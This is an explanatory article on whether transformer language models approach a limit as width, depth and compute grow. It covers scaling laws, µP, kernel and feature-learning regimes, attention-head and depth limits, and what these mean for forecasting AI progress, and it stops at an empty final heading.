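# Whether Transformers Approach a Fixed Limit as They Are Scaled, and What That Means for Forecasting

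## What it would mean for growing transformers to converge

A transformer is a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Nearly all large language models are transformers, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini series. As developers have trained larger transformers on more text, the networks' errors in predicting text have fallen along smooth curves. Many forecasts of AI progress extend those curves. One objection is that transformers do not converge to anything fixed as they grow, so there are no grounds for extending the curves. "Converge" can mean at least four things here, and they are easy to confuse.

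### How a transformer works, and what grows

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads set how much each token draws on the others. A head computes a "query" vector for one token, compares it with the "key" vectors of the other tokens, turns the matches into shares that add up to one, and mixes in information from the other tokens in those proportions. In "Maria thanked the nurse because she had stayed late", a head processing "she" might assign most of the total to "nurse". A small network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

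A transformer's size is mostly described by its width, the number of components in each internal vector, and its depth, the number of layers. Its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, sit mostly in tables whose rows and columns both grow in proportion to the width. Doubling the width therefore roughly quadruples the number of weights in each layer, while doubling the depth only doubles the total number of weights.

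Training starts from random weights. The model assigns probabilities to the next token at each point of a text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly, batch by batch, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts these tokens. It is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to each one, in units called nats. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats per token; at one tenth, the loss is 2.30. Developers usually train the model further after this stage, for instance on human ratings of its answers, as OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes. The curves discussed here mostly concern the first stage, next-token prediction.

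Scaling a transformer means enlarging the network, the data and the computation together. Li estimates in *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit* that compute is roughly proportional to width squared, times depth, times batch size (the amount of text per training step), times the number of steps. Doubling all four quantities therefore takes about 32 times the compute.

### Four meanings of "converge"

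A sequence converges to a value if, for any distance one picks, however small, all the terms from some point onwards lie within that distance of the value. The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on converges to 1, although no term ever equals 1. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on stays within bounds but does not converge. Shrinking gains do not by themselves show that a sequence converges. The running total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows by less at each step and takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10, yet it eventually passes every number.

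Anyone who claims that transformers converge has to specify the terms of the sequence and what grows from one term to the next.

Engineers most often say that a single training run has converged when further steps barely change the loss. The terms of that sequence are successive states of one network, whose size stays fixed, so its convergence gives no information about larger networks. *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a single-layer transformer with a three-token vocabulary "can fail to converge", but it uses the word in another sense. The result has no bearing on scale because it concerns one fixed model that generates text forever, and what may fail to settle is the mix of tokens produced so far.

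When theorists say that growing transformers converge, they usually mean that trained networks of increasing size come to behave alike, approaching a limiting network. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) explain in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* that one can check this by training the same architecture at several widths and seeing whether the outputs on a given test example, and the patterns in the internal vectors, approach fixed values. Whether they do depends on the parameterisation, which is the rule for adjusting initial weights and learning rates as the network grows. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that many theorists believe most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, a view the paper names the Discretization Hypothesis. They compare this to solving an equation for heat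 or fluid flow on a grid, where a finer grid brings the computed answer closer to the true, continuous one. They say that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it.

Transformers can grow in more than one way, so there is more than one limit to look for. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) proves a convergence result as the depth and the number of attention heads go to infinity. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) examines how depth, width, heads and initial weights must change together for the limit to be nontrivial. In practice, scaling also increases the amount of data and the number of training steps, so describing it would require a joint limit in all of these. Li notes that, for technical reasons, most existing work lets width and depth grow while keeping data and training finite.

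A third meaning is that the final losses of larger and larger models approach a fixed value, the loss floor. This floor should be above zero because text is not fully predictable. After "My sister's name is", even a predictor that gave every name its exact probability would often give a low probability to the name that came next. The average loss of such a perfect predictor is the entropy of the text. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, split a model's loss into this entropy plus a remainder that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If the text is a series of fair coin flips, for example, a perfect model has a loss of 0.693 nats per flip, and a model that gives heads a 60 per cent chance has a loss of 0.714. The difference of about 0.02 is the second model's excess loss, the only part that a better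 model could remove. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the same split as an exact identity, in which the floor depends on the task and does not change with scale.

Transformers' loss may not fall all the way to the entropy as they grow. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes the loss as converging to the entropy from above if training succeeds, and Henighan and colleagues have to assume that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could match the data exactly. If it could not, the loss would level off above the entropy. Recent estimates of the floor are close to the losses models already achieve. For example, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) fits a floor of 0.317 nats per byte of recent text, compared with a best measured loss of 0.334. Regardless of these estimates,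 loss cannot go below zero, so a loss that falls every time the model is enlarged must approach some limit, even if that limit is zero.

Lastly, most non-specialists want to know whether ability approaches a ceiling, a level of performance that no larger transformer would exceed. Carlini wrote in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that language models might be just getting started, or that transformer capabilities might "just have a hard limit", as those of support vector machines, an older machine-learning method, turned out to have. A model that answers every question on a benchmark has not necessarily reached such a ceiling, since larger models could still be much more capable.

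### How the meanings come apart

Networks can converge to a limit as they grow without the limit's loss being the lowest they can reach. Atanasov and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Under one common parameterisation, wider networks approach a definite limit in which the internal representations stop changing during training, and the test loss got worse as the networks grew. The losses in such a family rise towards the limit's loss from below. The limit therefore does not cap ability, since narrower networks outperform it and a developer could switch to another parameterisation in which performance improves with width.

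The loss can converge as transformers grow even if the models themselves do not. Suppose the average loss approaches a fixed value, but successive models keep alternating between being slightly better at legal prose and slightly better at recipes. If that value were the entropy, the models' predictions would have to converge, because a model with no excess loss gives exactly the true probabilities, though their internal workings could still differ.

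A loss floor also does not imply a limit on ability. Henighan and colleagues trained transformers to generate images, then trained them further to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. As the models grew, the image-generation loss levelled off towards its floor, but classification kept improving along a power law, even past the size at which the floor made up most of the generation loss. They concluded that important information may lie in the "last few bits". The same can hold in text, where one wrong step in a long proof ruins the proof but hardly changes the average loss over thousands of tokens.

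Ability could also stop rising while the loss is still well above its floor. The loss is an average over every kind of token, so a model might keep lowering it by memorising rare surnames without getting better at arithmetic. If losses became erratic in larger training runs, they would not approach a floor, but ability could still have a ceiling. According to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), models with the same loss tend to do equally well on other tasks, but the relationship is "far from absolute".

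These meanings of convergence are sometimes connected. In *Algorithmic Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) use a limiting network to derive a kind of ceiling. They count a network as having captured an algorithm if, after training on small problems, it can handle much larger ones with very few extra examples (a number that grows only with the logarithm of the problem size). They show that an infinitely wide transformer cannot capture an algorithm whose running time grows much faster than the cube of the problem size. The bound drops to the square under a further assumption about how fast real networks approach the limit. In their experiments, transformers captured sorting but failed at finding shortest paths, even with 40 layers. The theorem covers single-token answers and does not account for any gains from greater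 depth or from writing out intermediate steps. Deriving the ceiling took a separate proof about what the limiting network can learn, beyond showing that the limit exists.

### The scaling law and its extrapolation

The curves that forecasters extend usually have this form:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. E is the loss floor, A sets the size of the excess loss above that floor at a given starting point, and the exponent α sets how quickly the excess shrinks as compute grows. As C goes to infinity, the second term goes to zero and only E remains, so the formula has a limit on the loss built in. It does not describe the networks themselves or their abilities. A related version replaces the compute term with separate terms for model size and amount of data.

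The exponents are small, so loss falls slowly as compute grows. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, Henighan and colleagues fitted a floor of 3.13 nats per token and an exponent of 0.19, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 35 per cent of the excess loss. For language they give an exponent of 0.048 and could not detect a floor in the data available at the time. With that exponent, a tenfold increase removes about 10 per cent, and removing 36 per cent takes a ten-thousandfold increase. A curve of this type without a floor is a straight line on logarithmic axes. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) points out that with a floor, the straight line is only an approximation that works when the loss is far above E, and the curve flattens as the loss approaches E.

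To extrapolate, a developer trains several small models with different amounts of compute, records their final losses, finds the values of E, A and α that fit best, and puts a much larger C into the formula. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, using runs with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. The company made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without looking at partial results, and predicted the final loss on its own code with high accuracy. Extrapolation assumes that the same three numbers hold outside the range of the small models, which no fit can check in advance. Forecasting ability also requires a stable link between loss and performance on tasks. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on some programming problems as well, but added that certain capabilities remained hard to predict.

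### The claim and its two morals

The claim that non-convergence undermines such forecasts has no single canonical source. It circulates in several versions, often with "converge" left undefined. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. A trend can be extrapolated only if the systems on it approach a fixed endpoint.
2. Transformers approach no fixed endpoint as they grow.
3. Therefore the extrapolation of transformer trends lacks warrant.

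Mathematics gives some reason to consider whether transformers approach a limit as they grow. When one adds up many independent random quantities and rescales the sum, its distribution approaches the bell curve, and the gap shrinks as a power of the number of quantities. When a computer solves a differential equation in n small steps, the error shrinks as a power of n. In both cases the power law describes how fast something approaches a limit. Li asks whether scaling laws might have the same origin, and suggests treating compute as an index, each network as a term in a sequence, and measured performance as a test applied to each term. Anyone who believes they do will find a scaling law without a limit puzzling, since the curve would have nothing to approach. But the question is open, and Simon and colleagues write that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines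 the exponent.

Sceptics take the second premise, that transformers approach no endpoint, as a reason to distrust the curve. Optimists infer from the same premise that ability has no ceiling and will keep rising for as long as developers keep adding compute.

Both arguments change depending on what "endpoint" means. If it means a limiting network, the evidence for or against the second premise comes from theorems and from comparisons between trained networks of different sizes. If it means a loss floor, the evidence comes from the shape of loss curves and the entropy of text. If it means an ability ceiling, the evidence comes from what successive models have been able to do.

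## Limits as transformers grow wider

Sums of random numbers show why the limit of a widening network depends on its parameterisation. The sum of n numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, is typically about √n away from zero, so it has no limit as n grows. The sum divided by n goes to zero, while the sum divided by √n approaches the bell curve described earlier. Each component of a vector inside a network is also a weighted sum, taken over the components of an earlier vector. Widening the network makes these sums longer, and the parameterisation determines whether they grow without bound, shrink to zero or approach a limit. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses this comparison to introduce the maximal update parameterisation, or µP, which keeps the change in internal features the same size at every width.

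### A two-layer example

The problem appears even in a network that takes one number, x, and outputs one number. The network multiplies x by n weights, U, to get n hidden components. It then multiplies each component by one of n further weights, V, and adds the results. Its output is (V·U)x, where V·U is the sum of the products of matching weights.

Under the standard parameterisation, the weights in U start with a typical size of 1 and those in V with a typical size of 1/√n. Before training, the n products have random signs and a typical size of 1/√n, so their sum is about 1 at any width.

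One training step with a learning rate of 1 changes V to V + θU and U to U + θV. Here θ is a single number of ordinary size that depends on the input, the right answer and the loss. Multiplying out gives the new output:

(V·U + θ U·U + θ V·V + θ² U·V) x

The term U·U is a sum of n squares that average 1. Squares are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and the sum is about n. After a single step, the output therefore grows in proportion to the width.

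µP changes two things. The weights in V start smaller, with a typical size of 1/n, and the two sets of weights get separate learning rates, 1/n for V and n for U. The output after one step is then:

(V·U + θ (U·U)/n + θ n(V·V) + θ² U·V) x

The table gives the approximate size of each term, leaving out the factors of θ.

| Term | Standard, n = 1,000 | Standard, n = 10,000 | µP, n = 1,000 | µP, n = 10,000 |
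|---|---|---|---|---|
| From U·U | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| From V·V | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From V·U | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Under µP, the output after one step approaches 2θx as the width grows. Yang and Hu (2020) prove in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that, throughout training, an infinitely wide network of this kind behaves exactly like one with only two hidden components, whose weights start at U = (0, 1) and V = (1, 0). After one step, these weights become (θ, 1) and (1, θ), and their product is 2θ, which matches the one-step limit above. A finite network gets arbitrarily close to this fixed two-component network if it is wide enough.

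Networks with nonlinear layers can also have a limit, although they do not shrink to two components. In a very wide network, the components of each internal vector behave almost like independent draws from a common distribution, even during training. Theorists can therefore follow the distribution from step to step without tracking individual weights, and the limiting network is a rule for how that distribution changes.

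### Frozen features and learned features

Lowering the learning rate to 1/n stops the output from blowing up under the standard parameterisation, because the term responsible becomes θ(U·U)/n, which is about θ at any width. But the weights in U then hardly move. At a width of 10,000, a weight of about 1 changes by roughly one part in a million in the first step, whereas under µP it changes by an amount comparable to its own size. The hidden components therefore stay almost exactly at the values set by the random starting weights. The network can still fit its training data, because the 10,000 weights in V each change slightly and all these changes push the output in the same direction.

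Theorists call this the kernel regime. In the limit, each training step changes the network's output f at every input x by a simple rule:

new f(x) = old f(x) − η K(x, x′) g

Here x′ is the current training example, η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the loss at that example. K(x, x′) is the network's measure of how similar the two inputs are. In the kernel regime, K stays as it was when the network's weights were random. In the feature-learning regime, the internal vectors change by an amount that does not shrink to zero as the network gets wider, and K changes with them.

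Yang and Hu consider every rule in which the initial weights, multipliers and learning rate vary as powers of the width n. They discard the rules under which training blows up or the output never changes. They show that each remaining rule has an infinite-width limit that either learns features or follows the kernel formula, but never both. Under the standard parameterisation, the learning rate must shrink at least as fast as 1/n to keep the output bounded, and the limit is then in the kernel regime. µP is the only stable rule under which every layer's weights change as much as they can without making training blow up.

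A kernel limit would be a poor one for language models to approach. Pretraining is useful because a model learns representations of text that help with later tasks, and in the kernel limit those representations are no better than random ones. Yang and Hu tested this with Word2Vec, an early method for learning a vector for each word from text. The vectors for American cities and states stayed essentially random in the kernel limit, but the two groups separated clearly in the µP limit. The infinitely wide µP network also solved word analogies better than any finite network they trained, and the finite networks' scores approached its score as their width increased.

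Feature-learning limits are also deterministic. Two finite networks with different random starting weights learn somewhat different functions, but under these rules the difference disappears as the width grows. This is a strong form of convergence, since the networks approach one particular function at each step of training.

The proofs do not fully cover how large models are trained. Yang and Hu's classification applies to fully connected networks, which have no attention, trained by plain gradient descent. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends it to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, the usual choice for transformers. It finds the same split, except that a nonlinear "operator" regime replaces the kernel regime, and pretraining is just as useless in that regime. A more serious restriction is that Yang and Hu hold the number of training steps fixed while the width goes to infinity, so their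 theorem does not cover the limit in which both grow together, which scaling in practice would require.

Real transformers show the same imbalance as the two-layer example. *Tensor Programs V* reports on transformers of different widths over their first four steps of training with Adam. Under the standard parameterisation, the changes in the attention scores and output scores grew with width, while the changes in the word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens on entry) did not. A single learning rate low enough to control the scores would therefore leave the embeddings of a very wide model almost untrained. Under µP, none of the three changes grew out of control as width increased.

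Networks in use may be far from the µP limit, even though that limit exists. Developers like µP partly because the best learning rate for a small network stays close to the best for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* points out that this is only useful if the small network's function is still far from the large one's, since otherwise nobody would need to train the large one. The best learning rate must therefore settle at a modest width, long before the function and its loss do. The paper leaves open why this happens.

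### Attention heads and the two ways to widen them

Developers can widen a transformer by adding attention heads or by enlarging each head, and the two methods lead to different limits. This choice does not exist in fully connected networks. A transformer's width is usually the number of heads multiplied by the head dimension N, the length of the key and query vectors that one head compares. For example, a model with a width of 4,096 can have 32 heads of dimension 128 or 128 heads of dimension 32.

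To compare a key with a query, a head multiplies their matching components and adds up the N products, where N is the head dimension. If the two vectors are unrelated, as they are before training, the products have random signs and the sum is typically about √N in size. If training has aligned the vectors, most of the products are positive and the sum is about N. For a head dimension of 64, the two sums are about 8 and 64. Most transformers divide the sum by √N, which gives scores of about 1 in size at the start of training, but aligned scores then grow with N. Dividing by N, as µP requires, keeps aligned scores at about 1, but the initial scores shrink towards zero as N grows, so the head starts out giving every token nearly the same share of attention.

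It seems possible to avoid this choice by keeping the division by √N and scaling the weights so that each component of a key or query moves by only about 1/√N during training. The resulting change in the score stays about the same size at any N. Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, tested this on finite-size transformers that classify images. The best learning rate carried over from small N to large N about as well as it did with division by N.

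The workaround fails in the limit, however. Bordelon and colleagues prove that under stochastic gradient descent (SGD, basic training on small batches), a stable limit as N goes to infinity requires division by N. *Tensor Programs V* had justified the same rule by the alignment of keys and queries, but Bordelon and colleagues trace it to the backward pass, which works from the output back through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. With division by √N, the signals in the backward pass grow without bound from the second training step onwards.

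In the stable limit, where N is infinitely large, all the heads in a layer end up doing the same thing, so the layer effectively has one head. Heads normally differ because they start from different random weights. Dividing the attention scores by N makes every head's scores start near zero, and the remaining random differences average out over the N components. All heads then receive equivalent updates and develop the same pattern of attention.

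Bordelon and colleagues checked this by training vision transformers for 2,500 steps on CIFAR-5M, a collection of several million small synthetic images. They kept the number of heads fixed, increased the head dimension N, and measured the variance of the attention scores across heads. When they divided by N, the variance fell as 1/N², so doubling N cut it to a quarter. It did not fall when they divided by √N instead.

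Identical heads are probably a handicap. A sentence may need one head to link pronouns to names and another to link verbs to their subjects, and copies of a single head cannot do both. Bordelon and colleagues warn that growing a model in this way could use more compute without improving performance. In their small language models, trained on web text with Adam, increasing N helped considerably more with division by √N than with division by N. A developer who only wants the best model would therefore have reason to avoid division by N, even though it gives the well-behaved limit.

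Adding heads while keeping N fixed gives a limit without this defect. Bordelon and colleagues show that each head then behaves randomly and independently of the others, but the distribution of behaviour across heads converges. Because the layer adds up the contributions of many heads, the network's output becomes predictable even though individual heads do not. This limit exists at any fixed N and with either way of dividing the scores.

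Bordelon and colleagues tested the prediction with two-layer vision transformers with a head dimension of 4. They could not simulate an infinite number of heads, so they used the averaged predictions of their widest models instead. As they added heads, the squared difference between a model's outputs and this average fell in proportion to 1 over the number of heads early in training, but more slowly later in training. The slowdown matters because large models train for a very long time. The theory holds the number of steps fixed, so it does not guarantee that a wider model will be closer to the limit if it also trains for longer. Bordelon and colleagues expect finite-size effects to become significant when developers choose model size and training time together to make the best use of compute. Their exact results cover only SGD, and they handle Adam with rougher scaling arguments.

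With the usual division by √N, attention does have a limit before training starts. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, derive it for one layer with random weights and a fixed number of heads. As the layer widens, the attention scores keep varying from one random start to the next, but their distribution converges to a bell curve. For any given scores, the layer's outputs also follow a bell curve, whose spread depends on those scores. For example, if a head reads ten unrelated tokens, the variance of its output is about ten times as large when all the attention goes to one token as when it is spread evenly. Across random starts, the outputs therefore follow a mixture of narrow and wide bell curves, which is not itself a bell curve. Simulations of finite-width layers matched the predicted distribution.

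Earlier theories avoided this complication by dividing by N or by assuming infinitely many heads. Sakai and colleagues object that real transformers rarely divide by N and have at most about 128 heads, far fewer than their width. Their result does not conflict with that of Bordelon and colleagues, because it concerns untrained weights and the instability appears only after training begins. It does show that "converge" can mean something weaker here than under µP, since two very wide layers with different random weights have the same statistics but compute different functions.

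### Whether the standard parameterisation has a limit

Most developers of large models use the standard parameterisation and retune its single learning rate at each size. They find that the best learning rate falls much more slowly than 1/n, where n is the width, often roughly as 1/√n, and their models train well and clearly learn features. Yet according to Yang and Hu's theorem, if the learning rate shrinks as 1/n, features stay fixed during training in the infinite-width limit, and if it shrinks more slowly, the output scores diverge.

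*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) investigates why wide networks can train at larger learning rates than the theory predicts. One possible explanation was that real networks are too narrow, or train for too long, for the theory to apply. The predicted blow-up depends on weight updates aligning with the vectors they act on, and this alignment might weaken in wider networks. Haas and colleagues measured the alignment in transformers over about 2,000 batches of training. It tended to weaken over time, but by almost the same amount at every width, so it could not explain the larger learning rates. Another possibility was that training becomes unstable for a few steps and then corrects itself, but their analysis of a two-layer linear network showed that this could not explain them either.

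Their explanation is that the output scores do blow up, but this does little harm with the loss function that language models use. A model turns its scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. The cross-entropy loss, the loss in nats described earlier, depends on the scores only through these probabilities. Its slope with respect to a token's score is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct token, and the predicted probability itself for any other token. However large the scores become, the slope stays between −1 and 1. With a squared-error loss, the slope is the output minus the target. If the target is 1 and the output has reached 100, the slope is 99, so the next update is enormous and makes the error even larger.

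Haas and colleagues prove that this creates a range of learning rates, which they call "controlled divergence", where the scores diverge but training remains stable. The table shows what happens in each range as the width n grows.

| How the learning rate shrinks | Output scores | Features in the hidden layers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| As 1/n or faster | Stay bounded | Freeze | Stable with either loss |
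| Between 1/n and 1/√n | Grow without bound | Freeze, but more slowly | Stable with cross-entropy only |
| As 1/√n | Grow as √n | Keep changing at every width | Stable with cross-entropy only |
| More slowly than 1/√n | Grow without bound | Blow up | Unstable with either loss |

A learning rate that shrinks as 1/√n is the only one in the table that lets the hidden layers keep learning without making training unstable. It is also close to what developers had found by trial and error. It is an imperfect substitute for µP, because learning in the first layer still vanishes as the network widens.

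The proofs concern fully connected networks trained with SGD, but the experiments also included GPT-style language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. For language models trained with SGD, both the best learning rate and the largest stable one fell approximately as 1/√n. With Adam, the best rate also fell roughly as 1/√n if the normalisation layers, which keep internal vectors at a steady size, had trainable scale factors. Without trainable scale factors, it fell faster, closer to 1/n. Haas and colleagues also tested whether cross-entropy works well because it tolerates diverging scores. If so, its advantage over squared error should be large under the standard parameterisation and small under µP, where the scores do not diverge. Eight-layer image classifiers showed this pattern on two standard datasets.

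Whether the standard parameterisation has a limit therefore depends on the learning rate. With a rate of 1/n, it has a kernel limit, which no developer would want. With the rates that developers choose, the output scores grow with width and have no limit. The growing scores push the probabilities towards 0 or 1, which Haas and colleagues suggest may partly explain why neural networks tend to be overconfident. The hidden features change by a similar amount at every width, but that alone does not prove that they approach fixed values, because a bounded sequence need not converge.

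This result is the best mathematical support for the claim that transformers do not converge as they grow. It applies to the parameterisation in common use and shows that the model's output scores diverge. But they grow at a regular rate, increasing about tenfold for a hundredfold increase in width, and the training loss stays bounded. The divergence does not by itself imply that the loss curve will break down, since on this account training stays stable while the scores diverge.

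### What an infinitely wide network can learn

Even where a limit with feature learning exists, it could mislead us about real networks, because an infinitely wide network might learn things that no network of practical size could. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) proves that this does not happen for one class of networks, at least up to the coarse distinctions of complexity theory.

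The theorem concerns tasks in which a network must learn a function of a string of d values, each +1 or −1. A quantity is called manageable if it grows no faster than some fixed power of d, such as d³. For d = 50, d³ is 125,000, whereas 2^50, the number of possible inputs, is about a thousand trillion. According to the theorem, an infinitely wide network can learn a function from a manageable number of examples if and only if some network of manageable width can compute it to within a vanishing error; networks of manageable width can also learn exactly the same functions as infinitely wide ones from a manageable number of examples.

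Learning here is Bayesian. Instead of adjusting one network step by step, one starts with all the networks that random weights could produce and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. How hard a function is to learn then depends on how rarely a random network happens to compute it. Vaintrob and Hänni measure this by the reduced entropy:

s = lim sup −(1/n) log P(error ≤ ε)

P is the probability that a random network of width n matches the function to within a mean squared error of ε. The lim sup is the ordinary limit if one exists, and otherwise the highest value that the sequence keeps coming back to. The reduced entropy, s, measures how quickly P shrinks as hidden components are added. If s is 0.5, a random network of width 100 matches the function with a probability of about e^(−50), or 2 in 10^22. The theorem classes a function as learnable if its reduced entropy is not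 too large.

The proof converts between infinitely wide networks and small ones. To shrink an infinitely wide network, Vaintrob and Hänni sample a manageable number of its hidden components, preserve what those components do in the few directions where the data has shaped them, and replace everything else with fresh random noise. The resulting small network agrees closely with the infinite one on every possible input, not just on average. To go the other way, they replace each component of a small network with many slightly varied copies. A small network has few distinct components, so the number of copies needed for each stays manageable.

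Whether an infinitely wide network can learn everything that reasonably sized networks can compute again depends on the parameterisation, even when the architecture is the same. The theorem applies to a scaling closely related to µP, under which features change during training. It fails in the kernel regime. One counterexample is parity, which is whether the number of −1s in the input is even or odd. A small network can compute parity, but kernel methods need more examples than any fixed power of d to learn it.

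For the class of networks the theorem covers, approaching a limit does not by itself reduce what a network can learn, because the limit can learn whatever networks of manageable width can learn. But if a function would take an exponentially large network of a given depth, even an infinitely wide network of that depth cannot learn it without an exponential amount of data.

That class is very different from large language models. Its networks are fully connected and have no attention, and their inputs are evenly distributed strings of +1s and −1s, which look nothing like text. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that gradient descent finds the networks that Bayesian learning would favour. The bounds also get worse quickly with depth, because the power of d that counts as manageable rises with the number of layers. If that power equalled the number of layers, a task with 100 inputs could need a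 width of a million at three layers. At 32 layers, the depth of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that *Tensor Programs V* retrained, it could need a width of 10^64.

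## Limits in depth and in context length

A wider network computes longer sums inside each layer, whereas a deeper one applies more operations in a row, so a small effect in every layer can compound into a large one. The best-known example in transformers is rank collapse, in which the vectors for all the tokens in a text become the same.

### Rank collapse and residual connections

An attention head outputs a weighted average of information from the tokens, and repeated averaging removes differences. Suppose two tokens have the values 0 and 1, and each puts 60 per cent of its attention on itself and 40 per cent on the other. After one layer the values are 0.4 and 0.6, and after two they are 0.48 and 0.52. The gap shrinks fivefold with each layer, so after ten layers it is about one ten-millionth. In a real stack the collapse speeds up, because similar tokens get similar attention scores,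 which makes the next average more even. Dong and colleagues proved in 2021 that in an untrained stack of plain attention layers, the tokens' vectors approach a common vector doubly exponentially fast.

*Signal Propagation in Transformers*, by Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, proves that collapse also stops attention from learning. If every token has the same vector, any weighted average of the tokens is that vector. Adjusting the queries and keys, which only set the weights, then doesn't change the output, so training gets no signal about how to adjust them.

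Transformers use residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input instead of replacing it. Dong and colleagues showed that these connections prevent the token vectors from fully collapsing into one another at any finite depth. Noci and colleagues found that tokens still become more alike with every layer, and that their correlation reaches 1 in the limit of infinite depth. The remedy is to multiply each layer's output by 1/√L, where L is the depth, before adding it.

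Their formulas assume evenly spread attention and no nonlinearities. Without scaling, they give ten initially unrelated tokens an average correlation of 0.86 after six layers and 0.998 after twelve. With the 1/√L multiplier, the correlation levels off at about 0.15 even at infinite depth. In German-to-English translation experiments with 6 to 24 layers, deeper unscaled networks started with more closely aligned tokens, which could hold back their training.

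### The arithmetic of depth

The multiplier determines how the variance of the layers' summed contributions changes with depth. Suppose each of L layers adds an independent random term with variance 1 to some component of a token's vector. Variances of independent terms add, so the total is L. Multiplying each term by 1/√L reduces the total to 1, and multiplying by 1/L reduces it to 1/L.

Changes made by training mostly add up, as with aligned keys and queries, because all the layers adjust to reduce the same loss. For the total change to stay around 1, each of the L layers can contribute only about 1/L. A layer's contribution is its output times the multiplier, so with a 1/√L multiplier the output can change by only about 1/√L, which shrinks toward zero as the network deepens. With a 1/L multiplier, the output can change by about 1 at any depth.

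| Multiplier on each layer | Initial variance, any depth | Initial variance, 100 layers | Change in one layer's output, 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | 100 | No stable limit |
| 1/√L | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1/L | 1/L | 0.01 | 1 |

Bordelon and colleagues derive this trade-off for full transformers. In the infinite-depth limit, the weights inside each layer freeze under 1/√L, but the vectors passing through the network still change during training because many tiny changes add up. Under 1/L, the attention layers learn, but their random contributions vanish at the start, so a very deep untrained network does little to its input. In their experiments, deepening a vision transformer from 4 to 64 layers with the 1/L multiplier slowed early training, although the representations learned by the end were similar.

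Freezing becomes more serious if the head dimension also goes to infinity and the attention scores are divided by N, as a stable limit requires. The scores then start at zero and, under 1/√L scaling, stay there throughout training. The limiting network has no working attention, because every token averages over the whole text.

In Bordelon and colleagues' small language models, which used the 1/L multiplier, adding layers brought little or no improvement, while adding heads clearly helped. This is weak evidence about large models because the starting model had a width of only 64 and each run lasted 10,000 steps.

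In *Tensor Programs VI*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) prefer the other multiplier, 1/√L, where L is the depth. They consider every rule in which the multiplier and the size of the weight updates shrink as powers of the depth. If the multiplier shrinks more slowly than 1/√L, the untrained network blows up. Among the other rules, training blows up if the product of the multiplier and the update size shrinks more slowly than 1/L, and has no effect in the limit if the product shrinks faster. The remaining multipliers range from 1/√L to 1/L, and all except 1/√L lead to a limit in which neighbouring layers have nearly the same output, so much of the added depth is redundant. They call the 1/√L rule Depth-µP. With it, they trained networks of thousands of blocks and could reuse the best learning rate from shallow networks in deep ones.

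That result holds only if each residual block contains a single weight matrix, and a transformer's blocks contain at least two in sequence. Suppose a block multiplies its input by W₁ and then by W₂, and training changes these matrices by δ₁ and δ₂. The block's new effect is:

(W₂ + δ₂)(W₁ + δ₁) = W₂W₁ + δ₂W₁ + W₂δ₁ + δ₂δ₁

Under Depth-µP, each δ and the multiplier are about 1/√L in size. Over L blocks, the two middle terms each add up to about 1, but the last adds up to only about 1/√L and disappears in the limit. This last term lets the second matrix build on what the first has learned. Yang and colleagues show that two-matrix blocks perform worse than single-matrix blocks, and that the best hyperparameters for two-matrix blocks shift with depth. They demonstrate this on simple networks and on a transformer trained on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and conclude that every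 infinite-depth limit of this family has fundamental limitations when blocks contain several layers.

With the 1/L multiplier, the product term does not vanish, because each δ can be about 1. Dey and colleagues (2025) chose this multiplier for CompleteP, a parameterisation meant to keep every layer of a deep transformer learning and so save compute. Li names CompleteP and µP as the rules to test newer scalings against.

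Developers usually follow neither rule. According to Yang and colleagues, they leave the multiplier at 1 and retune the learning rate at each depth. The internal vectors of the untrained network then grow with depth without approaching a limit, much as the output scores grow with width under the standard parameterisation.

### Why the route to infinity matters

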